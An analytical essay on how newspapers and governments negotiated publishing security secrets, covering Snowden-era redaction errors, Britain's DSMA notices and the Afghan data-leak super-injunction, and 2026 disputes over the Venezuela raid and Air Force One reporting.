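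The hidden text included the name of the NSA employee who wrote the presentation, and showed that the agency was targeting al-Qaeda's branch in the Iraqi city of Mosul. The document also revealed that a terrorist group had once preferred a particular smartphone, a possible clue to how the NSA monitored the group. The employee's name was circulating within minutes, and someone set up a parody Twitter account. The Times blamed a production error and replaced the file with a properly redacted version. Techdirt played down the damage, arguing that the presentation dated from 2010 and that al-Qaeda can hardly have been surprised by the NSA's interest in Mosul. That argument seems fair about what al-Qaeda learned, but much less so about the exposure of the employee's name.

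Other newsrooms made similar mistakes. In *Media sometimes try, fail to keep NSA's secrets* (2014), the Associated Press counted at least eight accidental disclosures, which exposed the names of at least six NSA workers. Canadian television blurred its documents too lightly, and a viewer read three names by pausing the video. A Brazilian network showed two more names for less than a second. None of the six workers appeared to be undercover, but the AP found home addresses for several.

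Some of the errors were harder to foresee. The Guardian posted a document that seemed to identify a man abroad whom American intelligence was targeting, and a software engineer in California tried to call him to tell him. The paper had shown the document to American officials beforehand, and they had not objected. Paul Dietrich, who studied the published files for Cryptome, worked out how many communications the NSA had intercepted in Italy by measuring a blacked-out bar on a graph, pixel by pixel. The redaction covered the number, but the height of the bar was still visible. Dietrich supported the disclosures, but he pointed out that any competent foreign intelligence service would have done the same.

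The Guardian had avoided most of these problems with the cables by replacing withheld text with rows of Xs. Slides, graphs and video needed different methods, and several organisations were now handling the same material, each with its own staff. Consulting officials about what to withhold does not protect the information if technical staff then fail to remove it.

### One country left unnamed, 2014

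In March 2014 the Washington Post reported that the NSA could record all of a foreign country's telephone calls and replay them up to a month later. At the request of American officials, the Post withheld details that could identify the country.

The Intercept, a new online publication that Greenwald and Poitras had helped to found, went further on 19 May. It reported that the NSA was recording virtually every mobile telephone call in the Bahamas and one other country. The editors did not name the second country, telling readers they had specific, credible concerns that naming it could lead to increased violence. They had evidently rejected the Post's broader omission, since they named the Bahamas, where nobody expected violence.

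WikiLeaks, which had not promised to withhold the country's name, threatened within days to publish it. On 23 May Assange announced that the country was Afghanistan. He argued that withholding the name prevented Afghans from learning what had been done to them and seeking a remedy, for instance in an international court. He added that readers could confirm the country's identity from imperfect redactions in documents that others had already published.

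Assange's first argument also applied to the Post's omission of Poland and Romania, since people there had as much interest in knowing as Afghans did. But tens of thousands of American soldiers were still in Afghanistan, fighting an enemy that used telephones, and the editors of The Intercept were critical of the NSA. If even they found the warning credible, Assange needed a better answer than a general principle about censorship. The episode also ended like the Glomar hold. Two publications had agreed to leave out a fact, and a third organisation that had made no such agreement published it.

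### What the claims of damage amounted to

British intelligence chiefs described the harm in sweeping terms. Andrew Parker, the head of MI5, said the disclosures were a gift to enemies who wanted to evade his officers and attack at will. Sir John Sawers, the head of MI6, said Britain's adversaries were rubbing their hands with glee. After Rusbridger gave evidence, a government spokesman still said that publication had damaged national security.

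Rusbridger complained that such claims were vague and never attached to a particular story. He quoted four people in reply. Norman Baker, a Home Office minister, said he had seen no damage, as did a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee. A senior official in the Obama administration had praised the paper's judgement and care, and a senior British official had said in September that nothing published so far had risked lives. This evidence is also weak, because Rusbridger chose the witnesses, three of them were anonymous, and the British official's statement covered only danger to life. But it shows that people with access to secret information disagreed with Parker and Sawers.

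The theft could cause harm separately from the newspapers' stories. The NSA and GCHQ had lost control of the files before the first article appeared, and Robbins said in a witness statement that Britain had assumed since Snowden disappeared that its potential enemies might have them. Rusbridger had heard that 850,000 people had the kind of access Snowden had used. An agency that assumes Russia or China has its documents must change its methods whatever the Guardian prints. Terrorists and criminals, however, were unlikely to obtain the archive and could learn only from what journalists published.

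Rusbridger told the committee that MPs had directly referred to only one story, about Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. But Ellis had just criticised another, which mentioned a GCHQ staff group for gay employees. Rusbridger said that anyone interested would have learned nothing from the Tor article that was not already on the network's own site. This defence is incomplete, because a user could learn from the article that the agencies were trying to break Tor and which of their attempts had worked. No official has publicly shown that a target changed his behaviour because of the article.

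The most specific claim of damage came in September 2015, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that the Afghan government had shut down a programme the day after its exposure. He said it had been the most important source of warning for American forces in Afghanistan. He did not name the programme, but his description fits the telephone recording. If that is what he meant, officials had been right to ask the Post to leave out the country's name, and the harm they predicted followed once it became known. Clapper blamed Snowden, though the Post and The Intercept had both kept Afghanistan out of their articles. His account also implies that the programme could not survive once the Afghan government, or at least the Afghan public, knew about it. Commanders who relied on the warnings would have lost them even if Afghans were entitled to refuse the recording, though readers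 who think they were will weigh that loss differently.

Nobody has publicly identified a death caused by the Snowden stories or by the cables. Officials' other claims of harm range from the plausible but untestable, such as targets changing their encryption, to the well documented, such as American technology companies losing business. The government was poorly placed to complain about the lost business, because the NSA had put backdoors in products sold as secure.

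### What Dean Baquet concluded

Dean Baquet became executive editor of the New York Times in May 2014. A few weeks later, he told NPR in an interview published by WGBH that he had become "much, much, much more skeptical" of government requests not to publish. The Guardian and the Post had just shared the Pulitzer Prize for public service, and Baquet was still upset that Snowden had gone to the Times's largest competitors at home and abroad.

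He concluded from the affair that the public wants this kind of information and that publishing it "does not destroy everything". He also regretted the few times as managing editor when he had left out details after ominous warnings from intelligence officials. He said the government had made each danger sound very large and that, in retrospect, it had not been.

Baquet had a competitive reason to say this, since he was trying to persuade future sources that the Times had changed. His second lesson was based on the outcome of publishing a small selection of documents, which editors had read closely, discussed with officials and redacted, though not always well. We can infer little from it about what would have happened if Snowden had posted the whole archive online. Rusbridger similarly warned MPs that if governments treated newspapers as criminals, the next leaker would bypass them and post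 everything online.

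## Britain's notices to editors and the Afghan data leak

When the Guardian began consulting the British authorities about the Snowden documents in 2013, it had a channel that American newspapers lack. Since 1912, a joint committee of officials and journalists has advised British editors on what defence and security information to leave out of their stories, and editors have been free to ignore its advice. In 2023, the Ministry of Defence instead went to court over its own leak of Afghan data, and the resulting order stopped anyone from reporting the leak, or the order itself, for nearly two years.

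### How the committee works

The Admiralty and the War Office set up the committee with representatives of the press in 1912, the year after Parliament passed a tougher Official Secrets Act. Its confidential requests became known as D notices, short for defence notices, and many journalists still call them that. According to Allison's *How the DSMA balances security and privacy with press freedom*, the word "advisory" entered the title in 1993, and the body became the Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) committee in 2015.

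A senior Ministry of Defence official chairs the DSMA Committee. According to the committee's *How the system works*, four more members come from government departments and 17 from newspapers, broadcasters, magazines and book publishers. The media side picks the vice-chairman. Thirteen media members and four officials attended the meeting on 30 April 2026, according to the committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2026).

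The committee publishes five standing DSMA notices on its website. They cover military operations and plans; nuclear and other weapons; special forces and the intelligence agencies; sensitive buildings and other property; and people in sensitive jobs and their families. The government cannot add or change a notice unless the media members agree.

The notices are general, so the secretary advises editors on how they apply to particular stories. The present secretary, Geoffrey Dodds, is a retired brigadier. The Ministry of Defence pays him, but he works for both sides of the committee, and the vice-chairman has a say in his selection. He and two part-time deputies take turns on call. An editor describes the story, and the secretary consults officials if he needs to, then says which details, if any, he would leave out. He may advise only on national security, so a department can't enlist him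 just to avoid embarrassment. The notices don't apply to information that is already widely available.

The notices have no legal standing, and an editor can follow all, some or none of the advice. Refusing it is not an offence, but following it does not protect a newspaper from prosecution under the Official Secrets Acts.

The secretary counts his requests every six months. The figures come from published summaries for the periods to April 2025 (DSMA Committee, 2025), October 2025 (DSMA Committee, 2025) and April 2026 (DSMA Committee, 2026).

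| Six months to | All requests | From the media | From officials | From the public | About special forces | About intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 40 | 18 | 11 | 11 | 14 | 8 |
| October 2025 | 59 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 16 | 11 |
| April 2026 | 52 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 6 | 6 |

Journalists made 58 of the 151 requests, or only about three a month from the whole of the British media. By comparison, the Guardian alone had more than 100 contacts with British and American officials over its Snowden stories in 2013. The count excludes stories that editors published without asking, so it is a poor guide to how much sensitive material they print. In the latest period, the most common subject was the notice system itself, with 14 requests.

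### The letter of June 2013

When the standing notices are not enough, the secretary can write to every editor about a specific matter. These supplementary notices are rare. He drafted one in the 18 months to April 2026 but issued none. The best-known such letter dates from 7 June 2013, the day after the first stories about the NSA's PRISM programme.

Air Vice-Marshal Andrew Vallance, then the secretary, wrote to editors that none of the recent articles had contravened the guidelines, but that the intelligence agencies were concerned that further stories on the same theme might begin to endanger national security and possibly British personnel. He reminded them to seek advice before publishing anything about the agencies' secret operations, sources or methods. He marked the letter private and not for publication, but the political blog Guido Fawkes soon published it.

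Nine days after the letter, the Guardian, the only British paper with the documents, ran its story about GCHQ's spying at the G20 summits without consulting the British authorities. Most other British papers gave the disclosures much less space. It's hard to attribute that to the letter, since those papers had no documents of their own and may not have wanted to promote a rival's story.

The letter failed as a request to hold back. The committee became useful only later in the year, once Alan Rusbridger, the Guardian's editor, came to trust Vallance. An editor could safely show Vallance a story because Vallance had no power to stop it.

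### The Afghan spreadsheet

After the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in August 2021, large numbers of Afghans who had worked with British forces asked to move to Britain. David Williams, then the Ministry of Defence's top civil servant, told MPs in the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the ministry had set up its relocation scheme expecting to bring over about 4,000 people, including families. It received around 200,000 applications and tracked them on spreadsheets, without the protections of a proper case system.

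In February 2022 someone working for the government mistakenly emailed out one of these spreadsheets. It held 33,000 lines of data about some 18,800 applicants and their relatives. The ministry had rejected more than 15,700 of the applicants, but the spreadsheet still listed them as people who said they had helped the British.

The ministry did not know about the leak for 18 months. Then, on 14 August 2023, an anonymous user posted the details of ten applicants in a Facebook group with about 1,300 members. Vos, Singh and Warby (2025) describe what followed in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*. On 16 August a Daily Mail journalist told the ministry that several sources had mentioned the breach. On 22 August a journalist from Global, which owns the podcast The News Agents, also contacted the ministry. Neither proposed to publish yet, and both organisations agreed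 to hold the story after officials explained the danger.

Until then, this was an ordinary pre-publication consultation, and it had worked. The ministry still went to court. Chamberlain (2025) explains in *Secretary of State for Defence v Persons Unknown* that it feared another outlet would obtain the material and wanted an order ready to serve at once. William Colby had the same problem with the Glomar Explorer in 1975, when a dozen others had promised to hold the story but a columnist who had made no such promise revealed it.

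### An order that hid its own existence

On 1 September 2023 Mr Justice Robin Knowles granted the order. The ministry had asked him to ban reporting of the leak, but he went further and banned anyone from disclosing that the order existed, which made it a super-injunction. It applied to the whole world, so it bound everyone who learned of it. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who took over the case that autumn, knew of no earlier super-injunction of this kind. According to Press Gazette, reporters who knew of the order could not at first tell even their editors.

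American courts almost never issue orders blocking publication in advance. British courts can, but ministers still have to persuade a judge. Chamberlain pointed out that Parliament has never given the government a general power to stop publication in advance, even to protect national security. Judges must respect the government's estimate of a risk, but they weigh the competing interests themselves and have to consider whether secrecy could also lead to deaths.

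The ministry argued that the Taliban probably did not know that the spreadsheet had leaked. If they heard about it, the ministry said, they would look for it, probably get it, and use it to find people and kill or torture them. It estimated that between 80,000 and 100,000 people were at risk, counting relatives. By this reasoning, a newspaper could not have made its story safe by leaving out names, because any report of the leak would have alerted the Taliban.

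Officials expected to need about four months to protect people, and thought the Taliban would probably find out within weeks or months anyway, a moment they called "break glass". That moment didn't come, and the ministry asked for longer each time the order was due to end.

### The secret relocation scheme

Meanwhile a cabinet committee was deciding how many people to rescue beyond those who qualified under the existing scheme. Chamberlain (2025) records in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited* how the number grew. In November 2023 ministers asked for plans to relocate about 150 people and their families. In December they settled on about 200, and noted that this would not require hotels, which the government had publicly promised to stop using for migrants. In March 2024 they added 2,300 more, or 11,500 with their immediate families. By then the government was offering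 to move about 20,000 people, including those who already qualified.

It proposed to do nothing for about 80,000 others on the list or related to someone on it, beyond telling them if the news got out.

Chamberlain expected the cost to reach several billion pounds, enough to affect other government spending. Parliament had not debated any of it. The Bill of Rights of 1689 protects speeches in Parliament, so the order did not apply to them, but Chamberlain observed that MPs cannot ask about something they don't know about. Ministers told the Speakers of both Houses in September 2023 and made clear they hoped nobody would use this protection.

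Chamberlain had warned in his first judgment that ministers would be working in a "scrutiny vacuum". He accepted that they were acting honestly, but thought that decisions made under public and parliamentary scrutiny were usually better and more legitimate. Paul Lincoln, Williams's deputy at the time, told the Defence Committee that the secrecy made it very hard for officials to discuss numbers with the local councils that would have to house people.

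### Whether secrecy protected the people on the list

By early 2024 the news organisations, which had been observing the case, had joined it to argue against the order. In April and May Chamberlain had a ministry witness questioned on the evidence, something no editor in this history could do. Lawyers for the media questioned her in a private hearing. Special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers, then questioned her on the secret material, which the media and their lawyers could not see.

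On 21 May 2024 Chamberlain decided to end the order. His reasoning drew partly on Lewis Goodall, a journalist at Global, who asked what would follow if the Taliban already knew about the leak. Either they had the spreadsheet and the order was keeping their targets from hiding, or they had tried and failed to get it and would learn nothing from the news. The ministry thought it unlikely that they knew, but Chamberlain saw a significant possibility because the Facebook post had stayed up for days, Afghan applicants were discussing the breach in WhatsApp groups, and one warning had probably reached at least 65 families in Afghanistan.

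He was more troubled by the 80,000 people the government did not plan to relocate. On the ministry's own evidence, the Taliban were very likely to get the spreadsheet within a few years, so secrecy would only postpone the danger to these people and leave them without warning when it came. Meanwhile, they were deciding whether to marry, have children or move house without knowing their lives were under threat. He would have given the government 21 days to warn them before the news came out.

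The ministry appealed, and in June the Court of Appeal restored the order. Vos and his colleagues held that Chamberlain had not properly compared keeping the order with lifting it. The Taliban might already have the spreadsheet, but publicity would turn "a real possibility into a virtual certainty". They also rejected his hope that public pressure might win more help for those left behind, because that pressure could begin only once the news was out, when the Taliban would be searching too. They kept the order's existence secret as well. The ministry estimated a 25 to 35 per cent chance that revealing it would increase the danger, and the judges would not take that risk with people's lives.

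The appeal judges were right that a campaign in Parliament would have come too late for someone hiding in Kabul. Their answer to Chamberlain's point about warnings was weaker. They accepted that officials could notify people during the 21 days so they could try to help themselves, but replied mainly that leaving Afghanistan would become harder and more dangerous very soon after the news came out. They did not rule on the ministry's view that people who were warned could do very little. Chamberlain had not accepted that this was true of everyone, because much would depend on a person's money and contacts.

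Vos and his colleagues repeatedly described the evidence as undisputed. But the ministry, citing national security, had withheld its main intelligence assessment of the threat entirely from the media. The special advocates could see it, but journalists who knew Afghanistan could not, and Chamberlain had already found such journalists useful in testing what the ministry told him.

The appeal also delayed the news until after the general election of 4 July 2024, an effect that neither court discussed. Under Chamberlain's order, the news would have come out around 11 June. Like Americans in 2004, British voters chose a government without knowing about a secret programme they might well have argued over.

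### The review that ended it

The new government confirmed the relocation plans in October 2024, then asked a retired civil servant, Paul Rimmer, to review them. Rimmer had a background in intelligence and had not worked on the scheme. He and a small team interviewed Afghans already in Britain, academics, activists, allies and the United Nations mission in Afghanistan.

Rimmer reported in June 2025 that appearing on the spreadsheet was unlikely to get anybody killed. The Taliban had inherited the former government's records and could already identify the people who had worked for it, and neighbours generally knew too. He described the spreadsheet as "a 'piece of a puzzle' rather than a 'smoking gun'", and said the Taliban were now mostly hunting people who threatened their rule. He did not call Afghanistan safe, and cited an Afghan human rights group, Rawadari, that had documented 91 killings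 of former government employees and their relatives in 2024, up from 83 the year before, though far fewer than in the months after the takeover. He found no clear evidence that the Taliban had the spreadsheet, and thought they would want it even more because the British had gone to such lengths to protect it.

The government closed the secret relocation route on 4 July 2025 and applied to end the order. In his fourth judgment in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*, Chamberlain (2025) held that Rimmer's conclusions had "fundamentally" undermined the basis for the order, and he lifted it at noon on 15 July.

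The Afghans, who had the most at stake, had almost no say. *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Others* (Chamberlain, 2025) describes a closed hearing on 7 July at which special advocates spoke for several Afghans who had cases before the courts. Until then the government had in effect argued on behalf of people in Afghanistan, but now the ministry and the media agreed, and nobody was left to argue against them. The advocates asked Chamberlain to let the Afghans' ordinary lawyers know what was happening so that they could object. He refused because telling them would have taken too long and might have led to a disorderly disclosure, and because he thought a challenge to Rimmer's findings had almost no chance of success.

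Rimmer may well have been right, but by his own account his evidence was "often anecdotal". In 2024 the Court of Appeal gave great weight to the government's assessment that the list was deadly. A year later the High Court gave similar weight to a government review that found it added little danger. Afghanistan had changed in the meantime, which explains some of the difference. Chamberlain noted, however, that Rimmer had also drawn on information from inside government and from public documents. Chamberlain said he had received a secret witness statement explaining which of this material had been available to the first assessors. He left it to others to consider whether courts should give such assessments so much weight. Editors face a similar difficulty when an intelligence chief describes a threat they cannot check.

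### Speed, cost and accountability

Persuading editors was quicker than getting a court order. The Daily Mail and Global agreed within days to wait, while the ministry needed 18 days from the Facebook post to get its order. A voluntary agreement was also easier to reverse. An editor who changes his mind can publish that evening, but after Chamberlain first decided to end the order, almost 14 months passed before the public heard about it.

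The order was more reliable, however. Seven news organisations eventually joined the case, and none of them published the story. Chamberlain had assumed that it would leak, and praised them for their silence. If each organisation had a 5 per cent chance of publishing in any month, as assumed for the Glomar hold, even the two that knew at the start would both have stayed silent for 22 months only about one time in ten (0.95^44). The threat of prison for contempt of court, along with the journalists' own fear of getting people killed, kept them silent much more reliably than that. This reliability mattered a great deal if the danger was as great as the ministry thought.

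The Afghan case was expensive. It took more than 20 days of hearings in the High Court and two on appeal, and the ministry agreed to pay the media's legal costs as well as its own. The DSMA system, by comparison, has a secretary, two part-time deputies and a part-time assistant. The relocation scheme cost far more than the litigation. When the order ended, the ministry estimated that the leak would cost about £850 million, roughly half of it already spent, and Press Gazette reported that almost 7,000 Afghans had moved to Britain because of it. Chamberlain had expected a cost of several billion, and the estimate was probably lower in part because the government closed the route early. The often-quoted £5.7 billion is the National Audit Office's total for all the Afghan resettlement schemes. The secrecy did not cause most of this spending, since the government might have rescued the same people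 openly, but it prevented anyone outside government from arguing that it was spending too much or helping too few.

Nobody can read what the DSMA secretary told a particular editor, or find out which stories changed because of it. The committee publishes counts and minutes, and its media members could object if officials abused the system. The court left a much better record. On the day the order ended, anyone could read four judgments from Chamberlain and one from the Court of Appeal, which set out the government's arguments, the numbers and the judges' disagreements. The New York Times held its wiretapping story for more than a year, and gave readers only one sentence about the delay, which was misleading.

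But this scrutiny came after the decisions it might have influenced. Lincoln told the Defence Committee that for ministers "it was always about delayed scrutiny, as opposed to no scrutiny". Williams said that nobody had expected the order to last until the summer of 2025, and that the ministers of 2023 probably thought they would still be in office to answer for their decisions. Another party was in power by then. He accepted that the leak was a factor in his departure, though not the main reason. When the committee's chairman asked whether he was happy that nobody else had been held accountable, he said only that he was content to have left his post.

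A much narrower restriction replaced the super-injunction. *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited and others* (Chamberlain, 2026) bars anyone from publishing personal data from the spreadsheet without the consent of the ministry or the person concerned. The ministry can order people who hold copies to return or destroy them within seven days, but it must go back to the court before asking this of a lawyer or a journalist working for one of the seven organisations. Newspapers can report how the leak happened, what it cost and who decided what. This is close to what editors do voluntarily when they print a story without the names.

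## The Venezuela raid and Air Force One in 2026

In 2023 British ministers persuaded a judge to bar every newspaper from reporting a story. American officials still had to persuade editors, and two of their attempts became public in 2026. In January, by one account, the New York Times and the Washington Post delayed reporting a military raid on Venezuela for several hours after officials warned them of the danger to troops. In July an FBI official asked the Times to hold a story about the president's new aircraft. The Times published it anyway, and two days later prosecutors ordered four of its reporters to testify.

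### What the newspapers knew before the raid

In the early hours of 3 January 2026, American forces struck targets in northern Venezuela, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and took them to New York to face criminal charges. President Donald Trump had approved the operation at 10:46 the night before and announced it on social media at 4:21 a.m. That evening, Semafor's *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026) reported that the Times and the Post had learned of the raid shortly before it was due to begin, and that both papers waited after officials warned them that a story could expose the troops. It cited two unnamed sources familiar with the communications between the administration and the newspapers. Semafor described the decision as part of a long tradition, and mentioned that American news organisations had also kept quiet about a prisoner exchange with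 Russia while it was going on in August 2024.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio seemed to confirm the report the next day on ABC. He said some outlets had learned of the operation in advance and held the story for security reasons, but he did not name them. He may have been repeating what Semafor had published the evening before, though as secretary of state he was also in a good position to know.

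Joe Kahn, executive editor of the Times, then contradicted the report. He told a reader that the paper "did not have verified details about the pending operation to capture Maduro", had no story prepared and had not withheld publication at the administration's request. TheWrap's *NY Times Didn’t Hold Maduro Capture Story at Trump Admin’s Request* also quotes him conceding that Times reporters had heard about preparations for bolder action, and that on 27 December the paper had reported a possible plan for land operations by Delta Force, the army unit that later captured Maduro. Eric Schmitt, a national security correspondent, said on the paper's podcast that he had noticed specialised aircraft arriving in the region, some of which could jam signals or carry special forces. Kahn said that the Times had consulted the military about other stories, but that such conversations were "not relevant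 in this case".

Kahn and Semafor disagree less than they seem to. Semafor never said that the papers knew Maduro was the target. A reporter with an unverified tip that something would happen that night could have asked the Pentagon about it, heard that publication would endanger soldiers, and written nothing. An official would call that holding a story, but an editor would call it ordinary caution because the paper would not have printed an unconfirmed tip anyway.

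This doesn't fully remove the contradiction, because Semafor said that both papers held back after a warning and Kahn said that the Times withheld nothing on request. Nobody has published the messages that would settle it. Kahn spoke only for the Times, and the Post declined to comment to Semafor and did not immediately answer TheWrap, so nobody has contradicted Semafor's account of the Post.

### Whether they should have published

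Jem Bartholomew set out the critics' case in *When to Publish News of War*, a Columbia Journalism Review newsletter published on 5 January 2026. The constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to declare war. Rand Paul, a Republican senator, objected to the attack on that ground, and several allied governments worried that it broke international law. A senior Venezuelan official told the Times that at least 40 people had died. One was Rosa González, aged 80, whose apartment block was hit by an air strike. Bartholomew asked how journalists who knew in advance of a possibly illegal operation had decided not to report it, and whether their silence had helped Trump carry it out. He also gave the charitable reply that the mission may in effect have already begun and that publicity could have led to far more bloodshed.

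The timetable supports the charitable reply. The strikes began at about 2 a.m. in Venezuela (1 a.m. in Washington), a little over two hours after Trump gave his approval. Congress could not have met in that time on a Friday night, let alone voted. But Venezuelan forces could have used even an hour's warning, and Trump would then have had to call off the raid or send helicopters against people who were expecting them. Doyle McManus's test was how much time officials needed to get people to safety, and in this case they needed a few hours.

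Delaying a story by a few hours usually does readers little harm, because they can still argue about the matter afterwards. The Venezuela raid was an exception, because by the time anyone read about it, Maduro was in American hands and people were dead. The illegality test that the Post's national editor described in 2017 would not have helped much, because lawyers and politicians disagreed about whether the raid was illegal, and no editor could have settled that in two hours. Afterwards, the Times's editorial board called the attack "illegal and unwise", while the Post's called it a major victory for American interests. Both boards are separate from their papers' newsrooms.

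Critics have a better case about December than about the night of the raid, because reporters had watched the build-up for weeks and a public debate was still possible. But the Times published much of what it knew in December, including the possible role of Delta Force, and Kahn argued that its coverage gave Congress information it would not otherwise have had. Some critics compared the raid with the Bay of Pigs, but in 1961 the Times had also printed most of the plan, and the president went ahead.

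### The search of a Post reporter's home

At 6:05 a.m. on 14 January, eleven days after the Venezuela raid, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter who covered Trump's cuts to the federal workforce. They took her phone, two laptops, a recorder, a hard drive and a smartwatch. According to CJR's *Was the FBI Raid on a Washington Post Reporter’s Home* (2026), they had her unlock one laptop with her fingerprint and photographed messages that were set to delete automatically. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help, says the government had never before searched a reporter's home in a national security leak case.

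The agents wanted evidence against Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor's systems administrator with a top-secret clearance, whom they had arrested on 8 January. Prosecutors later charged him with five counts of passing on national defence information and one of keeping it. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 22 February 2027. In May a prosecutor told a judge that the leaks dealt with current military movements in the Caribbean and "specifically with Venezuela", according to Newsmax's *Judge Orders Release in Leak Case Involving WashPost Reporter* (2026).

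The government has a serious argument, since most editors say they would keep troop movements secret before an operation. There is no public evidence that Perez-Lugones told the Post about the raid itself. But if Semafor is right, the administration relied on the Post's discretion on 2 January and searched a Post reporter's home less than two weeks later, in a case that also concerned Venezuela.

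Prosecutors got the warrant without telling the magistrate judge, William Porter, about the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which restricts searches for a journalist's work unless the journalist is suspected of a crime. According to a Times report that CJR cites, the administration had decided on its own that Natanson had probably violated the Espionage Act, though it has not charged her.

On 24 February Porter ruled that the court, not the Justice Department, would search the devices. The department had offered to use a separate team of its own lawyers, which Porter compared to "leaving the government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter’s home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026). He also refused to return the devices immediately. CBS News' *Judge blocks DOJ from searching Washington Post reporter's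 phone and laptop* reports that he took seriously the presence of top-secret information in the case.

The department appealed, arguing that carrying out searches is the job of the executive branch and that judges lack the expertise to handle highly classified files, according to Stein in *Government appeals order that court will search Post reporter’s devices*. Judge Anthony Trenga ruled against the department on 4 May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

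The Post therefore won only part of what it wanted. Under the plan Porter described in April, a walled-off FBI team would make readable copies for him to review, so prosecutors can still receive anything relevant to the contractor's case. Natanson had used the devices to communicate with more than 1,200 confidential government sources, and by March her tip line had gone quiet.

### The request to hold the Air Force One story

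The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since 28 February, and a ceasefire broke down in July around the time of a NATO summit in Ankara, Turkey. Trump flew to the summit in a Boeing 747 that Qatar had given him and that his administration had spent $400 million converting into a new Air Force One. He said that he would leave on an older plane and that the new one would go ahead to a base in England so American troops could look at it.

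On Wednesday 8 July the Times reported that the Secret Service had urged the president to take the older plane because of security concerns. The next day it reported that the Qatari jet lacked some of the older plane's defences, including its advanced antimissile systems.

Before the first article appeared, a senior FBI official asked a reporter and an editor at the Times to hold it, without explaining why, and to identify their sources. They refused both requests. A Times spokesman gave this account to NPR (*Justice Department subpoenas New York Times reporters over Air Force One reporting*, 2026). The FBI declined to comment, so only the newspaper's version is public.

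If that version is right, the official gave the editors no reason to consider, let alone the compelling, specific one that Dean Baquet had asked for. Even Condoleezza Rice, who told James Risen in 2003 to destroy his notes on the Iran operation, explained why she was worried. By asking for the sources, the FBI official also turned a consultation into the start of a leak investigation. An editor can agree to cut a paragraph or delay a story by a day, but cannot give up a source to whom the paper has promised confidentiality.

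### The subpoenas

On Friday 10 July Jay Clayton, the U.S. attorney in Manhattan, subpoenaed the four reporters named on the first article, Julian Barnes, Eric Lipton, Tyler Pager and Eric Schmitt. They were to testify the following Wednesday before a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret and decides whether to bring charges. FBI agents delivered some of the subpoenas to the reporters' homes on Friday evening.

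Trump had recently nominated Clayton as director of national intelligence. Directors often make the government's case to editors, as John Negroponte did over the wiretapping and bank records stories. As director, Clayton might therefore ask the Times to hold a story after trying to make its reporters name their sources.

The investigation reached well beyond the two articles. Prosecutors sought phone records starting on 1 January, more than six months before the Times published. The paper's lawyers said this suggested that the government wanted "to forage for information" about the paper's sources in general, according to the Associated Press story *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*, published by KIRO 7. By mistake, prosecutors also asked for the records of two reporters' spouses and of one reporter's mother, a mental health professional with confidential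 clients. Stelter and Giraldo (2026) reported in *Trump’s DOJ says it will withdraw subpoenas targeting NY Times reporters* that investigators asked some officials to hand over their phones at the White House.

Judge Arun Subramanian heard the Times's challenge on 23 July. Under a federal appeals court precedent and Justice Department policy, prosecutors may subpoena a reporter only as a last resort. NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026) reports that Subramanian repeatedly asked how subpoenas issued two days after publication could be a last resort. Sean Buckley, arguing for the government, answered that they were, given what prosecutors knew at the time. He also argued that the attorney general's approval could override the protections for journalists.

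The judge was equally unhappy that prosecutors had obtained an order barring phone companies from telling the reporters about the demand for their records. A government lawyer had justified the order by saying that notice would reveal the investigation, though the department had publicly confirmed it days earlier. The lawyer called this an unintended mistake.

Prosecutors had asked to suspend the subpoenas for two weeks while they pursued other leads. Subramanian said he would quash them unless the government withdrew them, and Buckley withdrew them. The Justice Department then accused the judge of blocking the grand jury from hearing "core evidence" and said its investigation was continuing.

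The withdrawal gave the Times less protection than its lawyers' satisfaction suggests. The main fault Subramanian found was that prosecutors had turned to the reporters too early, which they can correct. They could question the officials who knew about the flight, examine those officials' phones, and then argue that the reporters were the last resort. Buckley told the judge that prosecutors would come back to him if they decided to seek new subpoenas.

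### The government's case and the decoy flight

Buckley had made the security argument in a filing before the hearing, quoted in *DOJ agrees to withdraw subpoenas for New York Times journalists*, an American news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. He wrote that someone appeared to have given the Times classified information while the president, senior officials and reporters were flying in foreign airspace, during hostilities with an adversary that had made clear it wanted to harm the president.

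This is a good reason to look for the leaker. An enemy planning an attack would want to know which plane the president is using and that another one lacks antimissile defences. An official who passed this on while the president was in the air risked other people's lives, whatever the Times then did with it.

The Times also had good reason to publish. Officials were privately contradicting Trump's public explanation for the change of plane, and the government had put into service an expensive aircraft that its own security staff distrusted. Later that month Trump said the jet would go out of use while it was "maxed out", which largely conceded the point. The missing antimissile equipment was the detail most useful to an enemy, and an official who had objected only to that detail might have persuaded the Times to omit it.

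On 10 August the Post reported that Trump had not flown out of Turkey on the older plane either. He had boarded it in front of the cameras, but minutes later an airport catering truck took him to a smaller military jet, a C-32A, according to the Associated Press summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump used elaborate ruse to fly out of Turkey following summit* (2026). He switched planes because of an Iranian threat to assassinate him. The journalists and White House staff on the older plane had orders to keep their window shades down and did not know he had left. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Plane Swap Fallout* (2026), Rubio was also on the older plane, and the Post later reported that the CIA had low confidence in the Israeli tip about the threat.

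The Times had therefore unknowingly repeated part of a deception when it reported in July that Trump left on the older plane. This may be why the FBI official gave no reason for asking the paper to wait, since an honest answer might have led the reporters towards the third plane. But a request to wait until the president had landed would have needed little explanation. Outsiders do not know whether Trump was still in the air when the official called.

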